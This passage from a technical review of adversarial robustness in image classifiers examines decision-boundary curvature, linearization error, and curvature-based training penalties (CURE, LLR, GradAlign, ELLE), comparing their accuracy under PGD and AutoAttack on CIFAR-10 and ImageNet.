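Unlike loss curvature, boundary curvature doesn't depend on the softmax, and multiplying the logits by 100 leaves κ unchanged. But κ is also measured at a point on the boundary, some distance from the image, and it describes only directions along the boundary, not the path from the image to that point. As with the church window plots, a flat boundary is therefore no evidence for claim (c).

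Fawzi and colleagues measured κ near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on two small convolutional networks, LeNet and NiN. The boundary was almost flat in the great majority of directions and clearly curved in a few. The curved directions partly overlapped between images. The team used 100 training images to extract 200 of 3,072 directions as shared ones, then projected perturbations onto the space they span. For LeNet, adversarial perturbations kept 64% of their length, compared with 25% for random noise. Noise confined to this space also caused more errors than noise perpendicular to it.

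This doesn't show that a curved boundary causes the errors. The shortest adversarial perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle, so it can't lie along a direction in which the boundary curves at the point where they meet. The overlap must arise because directions that run along the boundary for some images run across it for others. A network that responds strongly to certain patterns would be both more sensitive and more curved in those directions.

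Curvature seems to matter for universal perturbations, each of which fools a network on many images. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) concludes that a model with locally flat decision boundaries cannot fully explain how vulnerable deep networks are to these perturbations, and adds curvature to the model to explain the rest.

#### A measurement from 2026

*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) repeated the measurement on a much larger network, a ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10, using the smooth ELU activation so that second derivatives exist. Adversarial training had made the decision boundary flatter near the 50 test images examined, and the difference was clearer in adversarial directions than in random ones. A test on a WideResNet-70 with ten images gave largely the same pattern. The training method affected curvature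 much more than the architecture did.

They also searched for adversarial perturbations perpendicular to one another, starting with the shortest, and found 50 for each of 100 test images. This is hard to reconcile with linear logits. With ten classes, there are nine differences between the correct logit and the others, and their gradients span at most nine dimensions. An exact search on a linear network would use up these dimensions within nine perturbations, and no further perpendicular direction would change any difference. Yet at a Euclidean length of 0.5, the standard network failed on every image along each of the first ten directions. The search is approximate, so it may leave part of a useful direction for later perturbations, but the result still suggests that the logits are nonlinear over quite short distances.

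At that length, the adversarially trained network behaved more like a linear one. Its accuracy fell from 90.8% to 65.4% along the first direction but stayed between 84% and 87% along the next nine. At a length of 2, it too misclassified most images along all ten directions.

Both groups report a bias towards negative curvature near natural images, but they appear to use opposite sign conventions. The formula of Fawzi and colleagues gives a negative κ for a boundary that forms a sphere around the image, while Paiton and colleagues describe negative curvature as the boundary bending away from the image. The two findings may therefore refer to opposite shapes, even though the signs match.

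Paiton and colleagues also argue that earlier formulas for boundary curvature were inaccurate. One formula they list doesn't divide by the gradient's length, so its values grow with the scale of the logits. But the formula that Fawzi and colleagues use for κ is correct for directions along the boundary. The general formula printed in Paiton and colleagues' own paper has a wrong index, which makes a matrix of second derivatives asymmetric. The mistake has no effect if one coordinate axis points along the gradient, and it may not have been present in their computations.

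### Linearization error across the whole budget

Curvature at a point predicts the error of the linear approximation only if it stays roughly constant over the budget. Qin and colleagues avoid that assumption by measuring the error directly. For an image x with gradient g, they define

γ(ε, x) = max |loss(x + δ) − loss(x) − g·δ|,

where the maximum is over every perturbation δ that changes no pixel by more than ε. The definition needs no second derivatives, so it works for ReLU networks without a choice of step length. By construction, no perturbation within the budget can change the loss by more than |g·δ| + γ. If the loss is exactly quadratic, γ is at most ½s²‖H‖, or about 1.5 times the largest absolute eigenvalue at the usual CIFAR-10 budget.

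To compute γ, Qin and colleagues ran an attack that maximises the gap instead of the loss.

1. Compute the loss and its gradient g at the clean image.
2. Choose a random starting perturbation within the budget. A start at the clean image itself would fail, because both the gap and its gradient are zero there.
3. Compute the gradient at the perturbed image and subtract g. This difference, with its sign reversed if the true loss is below the tangent, is the direction in which the gap grows fastest.
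4. Take a step, bring every pixel back within the budget, and repeat. Qin and colleagues took 50 PGD steps with the Adam optimiser, which adapts the step size for each pixel.

The search may miss the largest gap, so it gives only a lower bound on γ, just as an attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. This lower bound can't certify that a network is robust.

Qin and colleagues tracked γ on the training images while they adversarially trained wide residual networks for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. The networks differed in the number of PGD steps in the training attack. For the last column of the table, they used a much stronger attack that targets every class in turn.

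| Steps in the training attack | Typical size of γ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | order of 10 | 84.4% | 0% |
| 2 | order of 10 | 83.7% | 0% |
| 4 | order of 0.1 | 87.7% | 45.9% |
| 8 | order of 0.1 | 87.2% | 46.0% |
| 16 | order of 0.1 | 86.8% | 46.1% |

A loss of 10 means the network gives the correct class a probability of about 0.00005, so an error of that size makes the tangent useless. An error of 0.1 is small compared with 0.69, the loss when the correct class has a probability of one half. Both γ and accuracy change abruptly between two and four steps, while going from four steps to 16 adds only 0.2 points of accuracy. On test images, too, γ after training was much higher for a network trained with two steps than for one trained with 20.

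Qin and colleagues adversarially trained every network in the comparison, so these figures don't measure the linearization error of the ordinary classifiers that the 2014 explanation is about. The values of order 10 come from networks with masked gradients, whose loss became curved during training against a weak attack.

There is also a reason why γ, when computed from the cross-entropy, can't detect the situation the 2014 paper describes, in which the response is linear and steep. Qin and colleagues derive the inequality

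|g·δ| ≤ √(2(γ + e)/p),

where p is the probability of the correct class at the clean image and e is the error of approximating the loss with the softmax term of the Hessian alone. If p is 0.9, γ is 0.1 and e is negligible, no perturbation within the budget has a first-order effect greater than 0.47. A low γ then means that the loss is shallow as well as straight.

A steep linear network, by contrast, has a high γ. In the earlier softmax example, the loss ends 2.1 above its tangent although both logits are exactly linear, so γ is at least 2.1. Computing γ for the difference between a fixed pair of logits removes this effect, so a linear network has a γ of zero even if it is steep and easy to fool.

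## Penalizing curvature and linearization error during training

In most of the measurements so far, robust networks are more linear than standard ones. Linearity may protect them, or it may only accompany whatever does. Training a network with a penalty on nonlinearity in its loss, then attacking it, can help distinguish these possibilities. Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that networks have adversarial examples because they respond too linearly. If that is right, making a network more linear should make it easier to fool.

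Two penalties from 2018 and 2019 had the opposite effect. CURE (curvature regularization) penalizes changes in the input gradient, and LLR (the local linearity regularizer) penalizes the linearization error γ. Standard CIFAR-10 networks fail on essentially every image under attack at a budget of 8/255, but networks trained with one of these penalties withstood attack on 36% to 53% of images. Neither penalty changes linearity alone, though, because both act on the loss, and a loss that is linear around a well-classified image must also have a small slope there.

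### Steep logits and shallow losses

LLR rests on a short derivation. For an image x with loss gradient g and a perturbation δ, the change in loss is

loss(x + δ) − loss(x) = δ·g + [loss(x + δ) − loss(x) − δ·g].

The bracket is the error of the first-order prediction. Its size is at most γ for every δ within the budget, so

|loss(x + δ) − loss(x)| ≤ |δ·g| + γ.

The two-pixel losses from the earlier examples, where each pixel can change by at most 1, show how the two terms trade off.

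| Change in loss | Largest first-order change | γ | Bound | Largest actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d₁ + 0.2d₂ | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| (d₁ + 0.2d₂)/6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| d₁ + 0.2d₂ − d₁d₂ | 1.2 | 1 | 2.2 | 1.8 |

The first two losses are equally linear, but one rises six times as much as the other, so a small γ guarantees robustness only if the slope is also small.

The same bound holds for the margin between two fixed classes. The second class can overtake the first only if the margin is no larger than its linearization error plus ε times the sum of the absolute entries of its gradient. The linear cat-and-dog classifier from the first section has a margin of 0.8 and no linearization error, yet FGSM fools it because the first-order change is 0.96. To make it safe on that image, training would have to shrink its weights by about a sixth without shrinking the margin. A network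 with linear logits can therefore be either fragile or robust.

For the cross-entropy loss, slope and linearization error are not independent, because the loss can't fall below zero. Suppose the first-order prediction says that δ raises the loss by a. The opposite perturbation, −δ, is also within the budget (if no pixel hits the end of its range), and there the prediction is loss(x) − a. The true loss at that point is at least zero, so the prediction is too low by at least a − loss(x). Since no error exceeds γ,

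a ≤ loss(x) + γ.

If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, the clean loss is 0.105. With a γ of 0.1, any perturbation within the budget then has a first-order change of at most 0.205. The first row of the table has a γ of zero and a first-order change of 1.2, so it can only describe an image with a clean loss of at least 1.2, where the correct class has a probability of 0.30 or less.

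When training pushes both the clean loss and γ towards zero, it also removes the slope. This largely explains how LLR can make a network robust even though linearity alone does not.

### CURE

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues wanted to know whether low curvature is the main effect of adversarial training or a by-product, so they tried to reproduce it without training on attacked images. Penalizing all the eigenvalues of the input Hessian would require many random directions per image. They instead used a single direction derived from the gradient, because the gradient overlaps strongly with the few directions of high curvature.

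1. Compute the loss gradient g at the clean image x.
2. Take the sign of g and scale it to Euclidean length 1. Call the result z.
3. Compute the gradient again at x + hz, where h is a fixed step length.
4. Add a multiple of ‖gradient at x + hz − g‖² to the clean loss, and update the weights.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues applied this penalty to networks that had already finished ordinary training. They trained for 20 more epochs and raised the step size h from 0 to 1.5 over the first five. They describe the pixel values as running from 0 to 255, but on that scale a step of 1.5 would change each pixel by only 0.03 brightness levels. They presumably used a scale from 0 to 1, on which the same step changes each pixel by 6.9/255, just under the usual budget.

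The table gives accuracy on clean and attacked images. The attack is 20-step PGD at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 10-step PGD at 12/255 for SVHN. The adversarial training figures come from earlier papers.

| Network | Standard | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.9% / 0.0% | 81.2% / 36.3% | 79.4% / 43.7% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 94.6% / 0.0% | 83.1% / 41.4% | 87.3% / 45.8% |
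| ResNet-18, SVHN | 96.3% / 0.9% | 91.1% / 28.4% | 93% / 33% |

CURE falls four to seven points short of adversarial training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that their penalty may miss higher-order effects, or that they chose its settings badly.

The robustness does not look like gradient masking. With 100 PGD steps, the wide network's accuracy fell only from 41.4% to 41.1%. An attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs left it at 44.5%, so PGD was not missing errors that are easy to find. Curvature fell steadily over the 20 epochs while accuracy under attack rose, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that reduced curvature is "a driving effect" behind robustness. But they did not track gradient size, which could have fallen over the same epochs.

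CURE was also meant to require little computation. Its penalty needs two backward passes, compared with about ten for a strong training attack. Updating the weights also requires differentiating through the gradients, so the saving depends on which training method CURE is compared with. Srinivas and colleagues measured about 500 seconds per epoch for both CURE and adversarial training with three PGD steps, compared with about 100 seconds for standard training. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) similarly reports that explicit curvature penalties make training about four times slower.

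### LLR

CURE compares the loss gradients at two points a fixed distance apart. Qin and colleagues instead search all perturbations within the budget for the one where the linear approximation of the loss has the largest error, and penalize that error.

1. Search for the perturbation δ with the largest gap |loss(x + δ) − loss(x) − δ·g|, as when measuring γ but with fewer steps.
2. At the δ this search reaches, compute the gap and the first-order change |δ·g|.
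3. Minimize the clean loss plus λ times the gap plus μ times |δ·g|.

The two penalty terms correspond to the two terms of the bound, but the objective isn't the bound. The search maximizes the gap, so |δ·g| at the δ it finds can be smaller than the largest first-order change.

Qin and colleagues used 10 or 15 search steps for CIFAR-10, with λ = 4, μ = 3 and a weight of 2 on the clean loss. Two steps were enough for ImageNet at 4/255. They increased the budget gradually over the first epochs. They also replaced ReLU with softplus because the bound assumes a differentiable loss.

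Most of LLR's computational savings come from the short search. On 128 TPU cores, 110 epochs on ImageNet took 7 hours with LLR and 36 hours with adversarial training, which used 30 PGD steps. LLR probably saved little on CIFAR-10, where it needed as many steps as ordinary adversarial training often uses.

#### Weak and strong attacks on CIFAR-10

If LLR straightens the loss, a weak attack should do nearly as well as a strong one. Qin and colleagues tested this at 8/255 with three attacks. The weak one takes 20 sign steps. The strong one uses 20 random starts and 200 steps of the Adam optimizer to raise the largest wrong logit above the correct one. The very strong one targets every wrong class in turn. They compared LLR with adversarial training, CURE and TRADES, which penalizes differences between the network's predictions on clean and attacked images.

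| Training | Clean | Weak | Strong | Very strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, softplus | 85.11% | 56.76% | 53.96% | 48.79% |
| TRADES, softplus | 87.40% | 51.63% | 50.46% | 49.48% |
| CURE, softplus | 84.31% | 48.56% | 47.28% | 45.43% |
| LLR, softplus | 86.83% | 54.24% | 52.99% | 51.13% |
| Adversarial training, published network | 87.25% | 48.89% | 45.92% | 44.54% |
| CURE, published network | 80.76% | 39.76% | 38.87% | 37.57% |

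The first four rows are Wide-ResNet-28-8 networks that Qin and colleagues trained themselves. Adversarial training has the highest accuracy under the weak attack but loses 8.0 points under the very strong one, where LLR loses 3.1 and has the highest accuracy. On a deeper network, Wide-ResNet-40-8, accuracy falls from 56.44% to 52.81% between the two attacks for LLR and from 57.94% to 49.79% for adversarial training. CURE is again last, at 45.51%.

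Qin and colleagues suggest that the larger drop could mean some gradient masking under adversarial training, but the choice of target class explains part of it. Of the 8.0 points, 5.2 were lost when the attack began to target each class in turn. An attack that always targets the current runner-up can target the wrong class even if every logit is linear, so the drop doesn't measure curvature alone. A locally linear loss should produce a small drop, but other training methods can too. TRADES lost only 2.2 points without an explicit penalty on nonlinearity.

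#### ImageNet

On ImageNet, Qin and colleagues compared LLR with adversarial training and with a denoising network, which is adversarially trained and has added layers that filter noise out of its activations. All three networks are ResNet-152s, tested on 1,000 images with the strong attack.

| Training | Budget | Steps in training | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 4/255 | 30 | 69.2% | 39.7% |
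| Denoising network | 4/255 | 30 | 69.7% | 38.9% |
| LLR | 4/255 | 2 | 72.7% | 47.0% |
| Adversarial training | 16/255 | 30 | 64.1% | 6.3% |
| Denoising network | 16/255 | 30 | 66.8% | 7.5% |
| LLR | 16/255 | 10 | 51.2% | 6.1% |

With 1,000 images, the sampling error on each accuracy under attack at 4/255 is about 1.6 points, so LLR's lead of more than seven points is unlikely to be due to chance. But the team didn't run the very strong attack, which might have lowered all of these accuracies, because targeting each of 1,000 classes would have taken days on 50 GPUs.

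At 16/255, LLR's advantage disappears and its clean accuracy drops by more than 20 points. Qin and colleagues attribute this to the size of the perturbation budget, since perturbations this large can visibly add parts of other objects to the image. The drop is also consistent with the linear approximation's limited range. A network can keep its loss nearly linear over 4/255 without giving up much accuracy, but keeping it linear and shallow over four times that distance leaves the network less freedom to distinguish the classes.

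#### Compared with later networks

LLR's best CIFAR-10 result, 52.81%, matched the state of the art in 2019 but is no longer close to it. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a web page that compiles benchmark results, has two much larger networks from 2023 at the top of its short 2026 list, with robust accuracies of 71.1% and 70.7%. Even a small network can now beat LLR's result. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Su and Zhu, 2026) reports 54.79% for a ResNet-18 with an adversarial training method from 2022 and a tuned activation function.

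The recent figures come from AutoAttack, which, according to RobustBench, lowered almost all of the robust accuracies that researchers originally published. The comparison therefore probably favors CURE's own figures, which come from 20-step PGD, more than LLR's. It also provides little evidence about linearity, because the newer networks differ in size and training procedure.

### Is penalizing γ alone enough?

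Qin and colleagues claim that the first penalty term, γ, is sufficient without the second. They argue from the logits. Let Δₖ be the first-order change in logit k caused by δ, and let p be the vector of predicted probabilities. The first-order change in the loss is then the average of the Δₖ, weighted by p, minus the Δ of the correct class. The softmax's contribution to the curvature, δᵀGδ, is the variance of the Δₖ with the same weights. The correct class alone contributes its probability p_y times its squared distance from the average, so

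p_y(δ·g)² ≤ δᵀGδ.

They then approximate the loss by its tangent plus ½δᵀGδ, with an error e. Since the true loss is never more than γ from its tangent, δᵀGδ is at most 2(γ + |e|), which gives the inequality mentioned earlier:

|δ·g| ≤ √(2(γ + |e|)/p_y).

Treating e as negligible is the weak step. e contains the network's own curvature and every higher-order effect, and Qin and colleagues do not measure it. It can be large even when the logits are exactly linear. In the earlier example where the margin falls from 6 to −2, the loss ends 2.1 above its tangent but the term ½δᵀGδ is only 0.08, so the approximation misses 96% of the gap.

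The claim survives without this approximation. Because the loss can't be negative, the first-order change is at most loss(x) + γ. Putting this into the LLR bound gives

loss(x + δ) ≤ 2(loss(x) + γ).

A network misclassifies an image only if it gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, which means a loss of at least 0.693. So no perturbation within the budget can cause an error if the clean loss and γ add up to less than 0.346. When the correct class has a clean probability of 0.9, a γ below 0.24 is enough. This guarantee depends on the true γ, but training penalizes only the largest gap that a short search finds.

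In experiments, γ alone provided most of the protection. The table gives accuracy under the very strong attack for CIFAR-10 and the strong attack for ImageNet.

| Penalty | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ only | 84.75% | 49.38% | 71.4% | 41.3% |
| γ and \|δ·g\| | 86.83% | 51.13% | 72.7% | 47.0% |

Both networks still did slightly better with γ alone than with adversarial training. The second term added 1.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.7 on ImageNet. The gain may be larger on ImageNet because a two-step search is more likely to underestimate γ. It may also be larger because more than a quarter of the clean images are misclassified, so their loss is high and a small γ is less informative about their slope.

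### Low-curvature activations

Another intervention changes the activation function instead of the training loss. In a two-layer network with a smooth activation σ, the Hessian of the output with respect to the input is a weighted sum of σ″ at each hidden unit, so an activation with smaller second derivatives might make the network more locally linear.

In *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021) adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 using ten PGD steps with a perturbation limit of 8/255. One activation function they used was x/(1 + e^(−βx)), which has a maximum second derivative of β/2 and approaches ReLU as β grows.

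| β | Largest second derivative | Accuracy on attacked training images | Accuracy on attacked test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 47.0% | 45.2% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 56.2% | 48.9% |
| 2 | 1 | 69.7% | 49.6% |
| 4 | 2 | 83.0% | 49.9% |
| 10 | 5 | 89.2% | 50.6% |

The paper's main finding is that low curvature nearly closes the gap between training and test accuracy. But it does this by lowering accuracy on the training images, and the networks with the most curved activation were the most robust on test images. Singla and colleagues also expected low curvature to improve robustness itself, citing the bounds from the CURE paper. Those bounds assume that the gradient and the clean loss stay fixed, but changing the activation changes both.

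In their CIFAR-100 experiments, the low-curvature activation (β = 1) protected the network from the effects of training for too long but did not raise the best accuracy it could reach. At the end of training, accuracy on attacked test images was 24.3% with β = 1 and 18.8% with ReLU. When they stopped each run at its best point on validation images, the figures were 25.8% and 25.9%.

This effect did not require a smooth activation function. LeakyReLU multiplies negative inputs by a constant k instead of setting them to zero, so it still has a kink, but a milder one. The gap between training and test accuracy under attack was 4 points with k = 0.5 and 33 points with k = 0, which is ordinary ReLU. Test accuracy was about the same, at 48.7% and 49.5%.

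In 2026, Yu and colleagues tested a wider range of activations using three adversarial training methods. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was highest when the activation's largest second derivative was between 4 and 10, and declined on either side. This agrees with Singla and colleagues, whose best activation had a largest second derivative of 5. Each setting had only one training run, so small differences between neighbouring values mean little, but the same pattern appeared for two architectures and on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

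Yu and colleagues offer an explanation based on curvature with respect to the weights. In networks with standard training, they found that the diagonal of the weight Hessian was smallest in the same range of 4 to 10. That may help to explain why some activations train better, but it doesn't show how linear the loss is as the input changes.

An activation's second derivative also may not control input curvature at all. Softplus with sharpness β satisfies softplus(x; β) = softplus(βx; 1)/β, so enlarging the weights before a unit and shrinking those after it has exactly the same effect as using a sharper activation. Weight decay and other details of training make this less likely but don't prevent it. Results from Qin and colleagues show how much such details matter. Replacing ReLU with softplus, whose largest second derivative is 0.25, raised the accuracy of adversarial training on Wide-ResNet-40-8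 under the very strong attack from 46.89% to 49.79%, but TRADES changed little, from 50.84% to 50.53%.

### Slope, curvature or a better training attack?

The penalties could make networks robust by reducing curvature, by shrinking gradients, or by preventing training from producing a network on which the training attack misses adversarial examples that exist. Separating the first two explanations requires comparing networks that differ in curvature but have equally large gradients.

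In 2022, Srinivas and colleagues proved that a network's normalised curvature (curvature divided by gradient length) is at most a sum over its layers, in which each layer contributes its own curvature times the slopes of the layers up to it. They limited curvature by replacing ReLU with a softplus shifted to pass through zero. This function becomes a straight line as its parameter β shrinks, and the network learns β under a penalty on its size. They limited slope by fixing the largest factor by which any convolution can stretch a signal at 1, and by penalizing the scale of the normalization layers. Limiting slope prevents training from getting around the curvature penalty by enlarging the weights. The full method raised training time by only about 60%.

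They compared the resulting low-curvature network with several other ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, including one trained with a plain penalty on the length of the loss gradient. The last two columns give accuracy under PGD with perturbations of Euclidean length 0.1 and 0.2.

| Training | Gradient length | Normalised curvature | Clean | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.7 | 271 | 77.4% | 37.6% | 16.1% |
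| Softplus and weight decay | 18.1 | 70 | 77.4% | 38.0% | 16.2% |
| Low-curvature network | 22.0 | 70 | 77.2% | 39.7% | 17.7% |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 89 | 77.2% | 61.1% | 38.1% |
| CURE | 8.9 | 116 | 76.5% | 61.3% | 39.0% |
| Low curvature and gradient penalty | 9.9 | 25 | 77.3% | 63.4% | 42.7% |
| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 64 | 77.0% | 64.7% | 45.0% |

Cutting normalised curvature to a quarter while the gradient stayed large improved accuracy at distance 0.1 by about two points in one case and half a point in the other. The gradient penalty, which halved the slope, improved it by more than 23 points. At these distances, enforcing linearity does not make a network fragile, but it does little to protect it, as the formula from 2014 implies.

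Curvature matters more once the gradient is small. Adding the low-curvature design to the gradient penalty raised accuracy by 0.8 points at a perturbation length of 0.05, 2.3 at 0.1, 3.8 at 0.15 and 4.6 at 0.2, even though the gradient became slightly larger. It is plausible that the benefit grows with perturbation length, because the error of the linear approximation grows faster with distance than the first-order change does.

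CURE, which is designed to reduce curvature, behaves here almost exactly like the gradient penalty. The two networks have the same gradient length, and their accuracies differ by less than a percentage point at every distance tested. The form of CURE's penalty, the squared change in the loss gradient over a step hz, suggests why. Consider a two-class classifier with linear logits and a margin of 2, and suppose the step lowers the margin to −2. The loss gradient has length (1 − p)‖∇m‖, where p is the probability of the correct class and ∇m is the margin's gradient, so the penalty is (‖∇m‖Δp)², where Δp is the change in p. If training halves ∇m while the margin stays at 2, the same step lowers the margin only to 0. This also halves Δp, so the penalty falls by a factor of 16, even though the logits had no curvature to remove. CURE's success is therefore poor evidence that low curvature, as distinct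 from a small slope, drives robustness.

The gradient penalty doesn't isolate the effect of slope either, because it also cut normalised curvature to a third. Srinivas and colleagues attribute this to the softmax's part of the loss Hessian, which contains the logits' gradients. The table therefore shows that lower curvature is not sufficient, but not whether a smaller slope would be sufficient without lower curvature. The networks with masked gradients suggest it would not be, since a loss can be nearly flat at the clean image and rise steeply a short distance away.

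A different experiment by Qin and colleagues provides evidence on the training attack. They trained Wide-ResNet-28-8 networks on CIFAR-10 with only one or two search steps, using either adversarial training or LLR with γ as the only penalty.

| Training | Steps | Clean | Very strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 1 | 88.45% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 2 | 76.63% | 0% |
| LLR, γ only | 1 | 93.03% | 1.60% |
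| LLR, γ only | 2 | 90.46% | 44.50% |

A network can weaken the training attack by bending the loss to mask its gradients. This raises γ, so LLR penalizes it, provided that LLR's search finds the bend. One search step is evidently not enough, but two steps gave a network about as linear on test images as 20-step adversarial training did. LLR therefore helps partly by making the training signal less vulnerable to gradient masking. Penalties designed for one-step adversarial training, such as ELLE (described in *SORA*, 2026), apply the same idea to an attack that takes even less compute.

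CURE reached 36% to 41% accuracy under PGD by comparing gradients, without ever training on the loss of an attacked image, so a better attack can't be the whole explanation. A smaller slope explains this result more simply, but the loss must also be fairly straight for the slope to stay small all the way to the edge of the perturbation budget.

How much straightness contributes at the usual budget remains uncertain. Srinivas and colleagues separate slope from curvature most clearly, but only up to a perturbation length of 0.2, while a full perturbation of 8/255 has a length of 1.74. At nearly nine times the distance, the tangent's error could grow from a minor correction to more than the slope term. Qin and colleagues worked at the full budget, but they removed only the slope term from LLR and never trained with the slope term alone. Training one network with only the slope term, and another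 with a penalty on the linearization error of a logit difference instead of the loss, would separate slope from curvature at the distance most published attacks use.

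## Keeping the loss linear in single-step adversarial training

If single-step adversarial training with FGSM collapses because the loss stops being locally linear, a penalty that keeps the loss linear should prevent the collapse without any change to the attack. Researchers have built several such penalties since 2020, and they usually prevent the collapse on the standard image datasets, but so do some methods that don't penalize nonlinearity.

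FGSM can find the worst perturbation even when the loss isn't linear. It does so whenever no entry of the gradient changes sign within the perturbation budget, and it also did so on the curved two-pixel loss d₁ + 0.2d₂ + d₁d₂. Experiments are needed to determine how much linearity a network needs in practice.

### GradAlign

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, turned gradient alignment into a penalty called GradAlign. They add this term to the loss on the FGSM image:

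λ · [1 − cos(g(x), g(x + η))]

Here g is the loss gradient, η is a random perturbation within the budget, and λ sets the penalty's weight. In one of their FGSM runs at 8/255, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch as the network collapsed, so the bracketed term would have risen from 0.05 to 0.95.

The cosine ignores the gradient's length, so a network can't reduce this penalty just by making its loss shallower, as it can with CURE. GradAlign is therefore a cleaner test of whether the gradient's direction matters. It allows the gradient's length to change along the path, since FGSM requires only that the direction stay the same.

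Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs at perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 16/255, with five random seeds each. They tested the networks with 50-step PGD and ten restarts. Up to 6/255, all training methods did about equally well. Starting FGSM from a random point kept training working up to 9/255, but accuracy under attack was 0% at 10/255. With GradAlign, FGSM training didn't collapse at any budget up to 16/255, or in further tests at 24/255 and 32/255.

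It also prevented collapse over 200 epochs of training. Robustness on test images did decline slightly and gradually after 30 epochs, an effect known as robust overfitting that also occurs in multi-step training. Training with two-step PGD can collapse too, though at larger budgets than with FGSM, and GradAlign prevented this at 16/255.

In a smaller experiment, on a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters, the nonlinearity came from one filter that had become an edge detector and amplified pixel noise. Setting this filter to zero after the collapse raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, its level before the collapse. The team couldn't find individual filters that caused the nonlinearity in deep networks.

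The ImageNet results are less consistent. Plain FGSM training didn't collapse at 2/255 or 4/255, so there was no collapse for GradAlign to prevent. At 6/255, the random-start version failed after three epochs while plain FGSM survived, the reverse of the pattern on CIFAR-10. Andriushchenko and Flammarion didn't repeat their ImageNet runs with different seeds, so the budget at which FGSM fails there is uncertain.

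GradAlign's main drawback is that training takes about three times as long as with plain FGSM. Its penalty contains input gradients, so updating the weights requires differentiating through the calculation of those gradients, which is called double backpropagation.

### ELLE

The ELLE penalty, from *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting* (Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues, 2024), avoids double backpropagation by comparing losses instead of gradients. It uses the fact that a linear function's value at a point between two others is the weighted average of its values at those two.

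1. Draw two random points a and b within the budget around the image, and a random number α between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the loss at a, at b and at the point c = (1 − α)a + αb.
3. Subtract the interpolated loss, (1 − α)·loss(a) + α·loss(b), from the loss at c.
4. Square the gap, multiply it by λ and add it to the loss on the FGSM image.

Take the two-pixel loss that fools FGSM, d₁ + 0.2d₂ − d₁d₂, with α = 0.5.

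| Point | Changes to the two pixels | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| a | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.44 |
| b | (−0.4, −0.2) | −0.52 |
| c | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.20 |

Interpolation predicts a change of −0.04 at c, so the gap is 0.24 and its square is about 0.058. Without the product term, the loss would be linear and the gap would be zero.

The gap measures curvature along the line between a and b. For a smooth loss with Hessian H, its size is approximately

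½α(1 − α) · |(a − b)ᵀH(a − b)|,

with an error that grows as the cube of the distance between the points. In the example, a − b is (1.2, 0.8) and the curvature term is −1.92, so the formula gives ½ × 0.25 × 1.92 = 0.24. The match is exact because the loss is quadratic. ReLU networks have no useful second derivatives, but the gap still registers bends between the two points.

ELLE samples random directions, so it barely detects curvature concentrated in a single direction. The two CIFAR-10 Hessians from the discussion of the Frobenius norm illustrate this at a budget of 8/255. When the Hessian has a single nonzero eigenvalue of 10, ELLE's average gap is at most about 0.0008, although an attack along the curved direction can produce an error of 15. When all the eigenvalues are 0.18, the average gap could reach about 0.045. ELLE still works, which suggests that collapse bends the loss in many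 directions at once. The low gradient alignment of collapsed networks is consistent with this, because it is also measured at random points.

ELLE's penalty acts on the cross-entropy, so it also includes the softmax's curvature. A network can reduce the penalty partly by making its logits less steep, which makes ELLE a less pure test of linearity than GradAlign.

An adaptive version, ELLE-A, starts with no penalty. The penalty weight rises to its full value when the squared gap exceeds its past average by two standard deviations, then decays. Abad Rocamora and colleagues introduced ELLE-A after noticing that ELLE's linearity error was about ten times smaller than plain FGSM's during the first 15 epochs. FGSM training was still working then, so ELLE was enforcing more linearity than the network needed.

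### Accuracy, budgets and training time

Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared several penalties by training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, with clean accuracy in brackets. Their version of LLR checks one random perturbation instead of searching for the worst one.

| Training | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM with simplified LLR | 42.2% (75.0%) | 16.9% (42.8%) |
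| FGSM with CURE | 43.6% (77.7%) | 18.3% (52.5%) |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 44.7% (80.5%) | 17.5% (44.4%) |
| FGSM with ELLE | 42.8% (80.1%) | 18.3% (59.7%) |
| FGSM with ELLE-A | 44.3% (79.8%) | 18.0% (59.2%) |
| Ten-step PGD | 47.0% (79.1%) | 24.8% (59.6%) |

Plain FGSM training ends at 0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Every penalty prevents this, even though the penalties measure nonlinearity in different ways. This is good evidence that lost linearity is part of the failure. The best penalty still trails ten-step PGD training by 2.3 points at 8/255 and by 6.5 points at 16/255.

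GradAlign's results at 16/255 were unstable, with a standard deviation of 15 points in clean accuracy. In the same team's tests, it also did poorly on CIFAR-10 at budgets above 16/255 and gave erratic results on CIFAR-100.

 

Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not have this problem on CIFAR-10, so the outcome probably depends on the penalty's weight and other settings. Abad Rocamora and colleagues couldn't find settings that made GradAlign match ELLE-A at large perturbation budgets.

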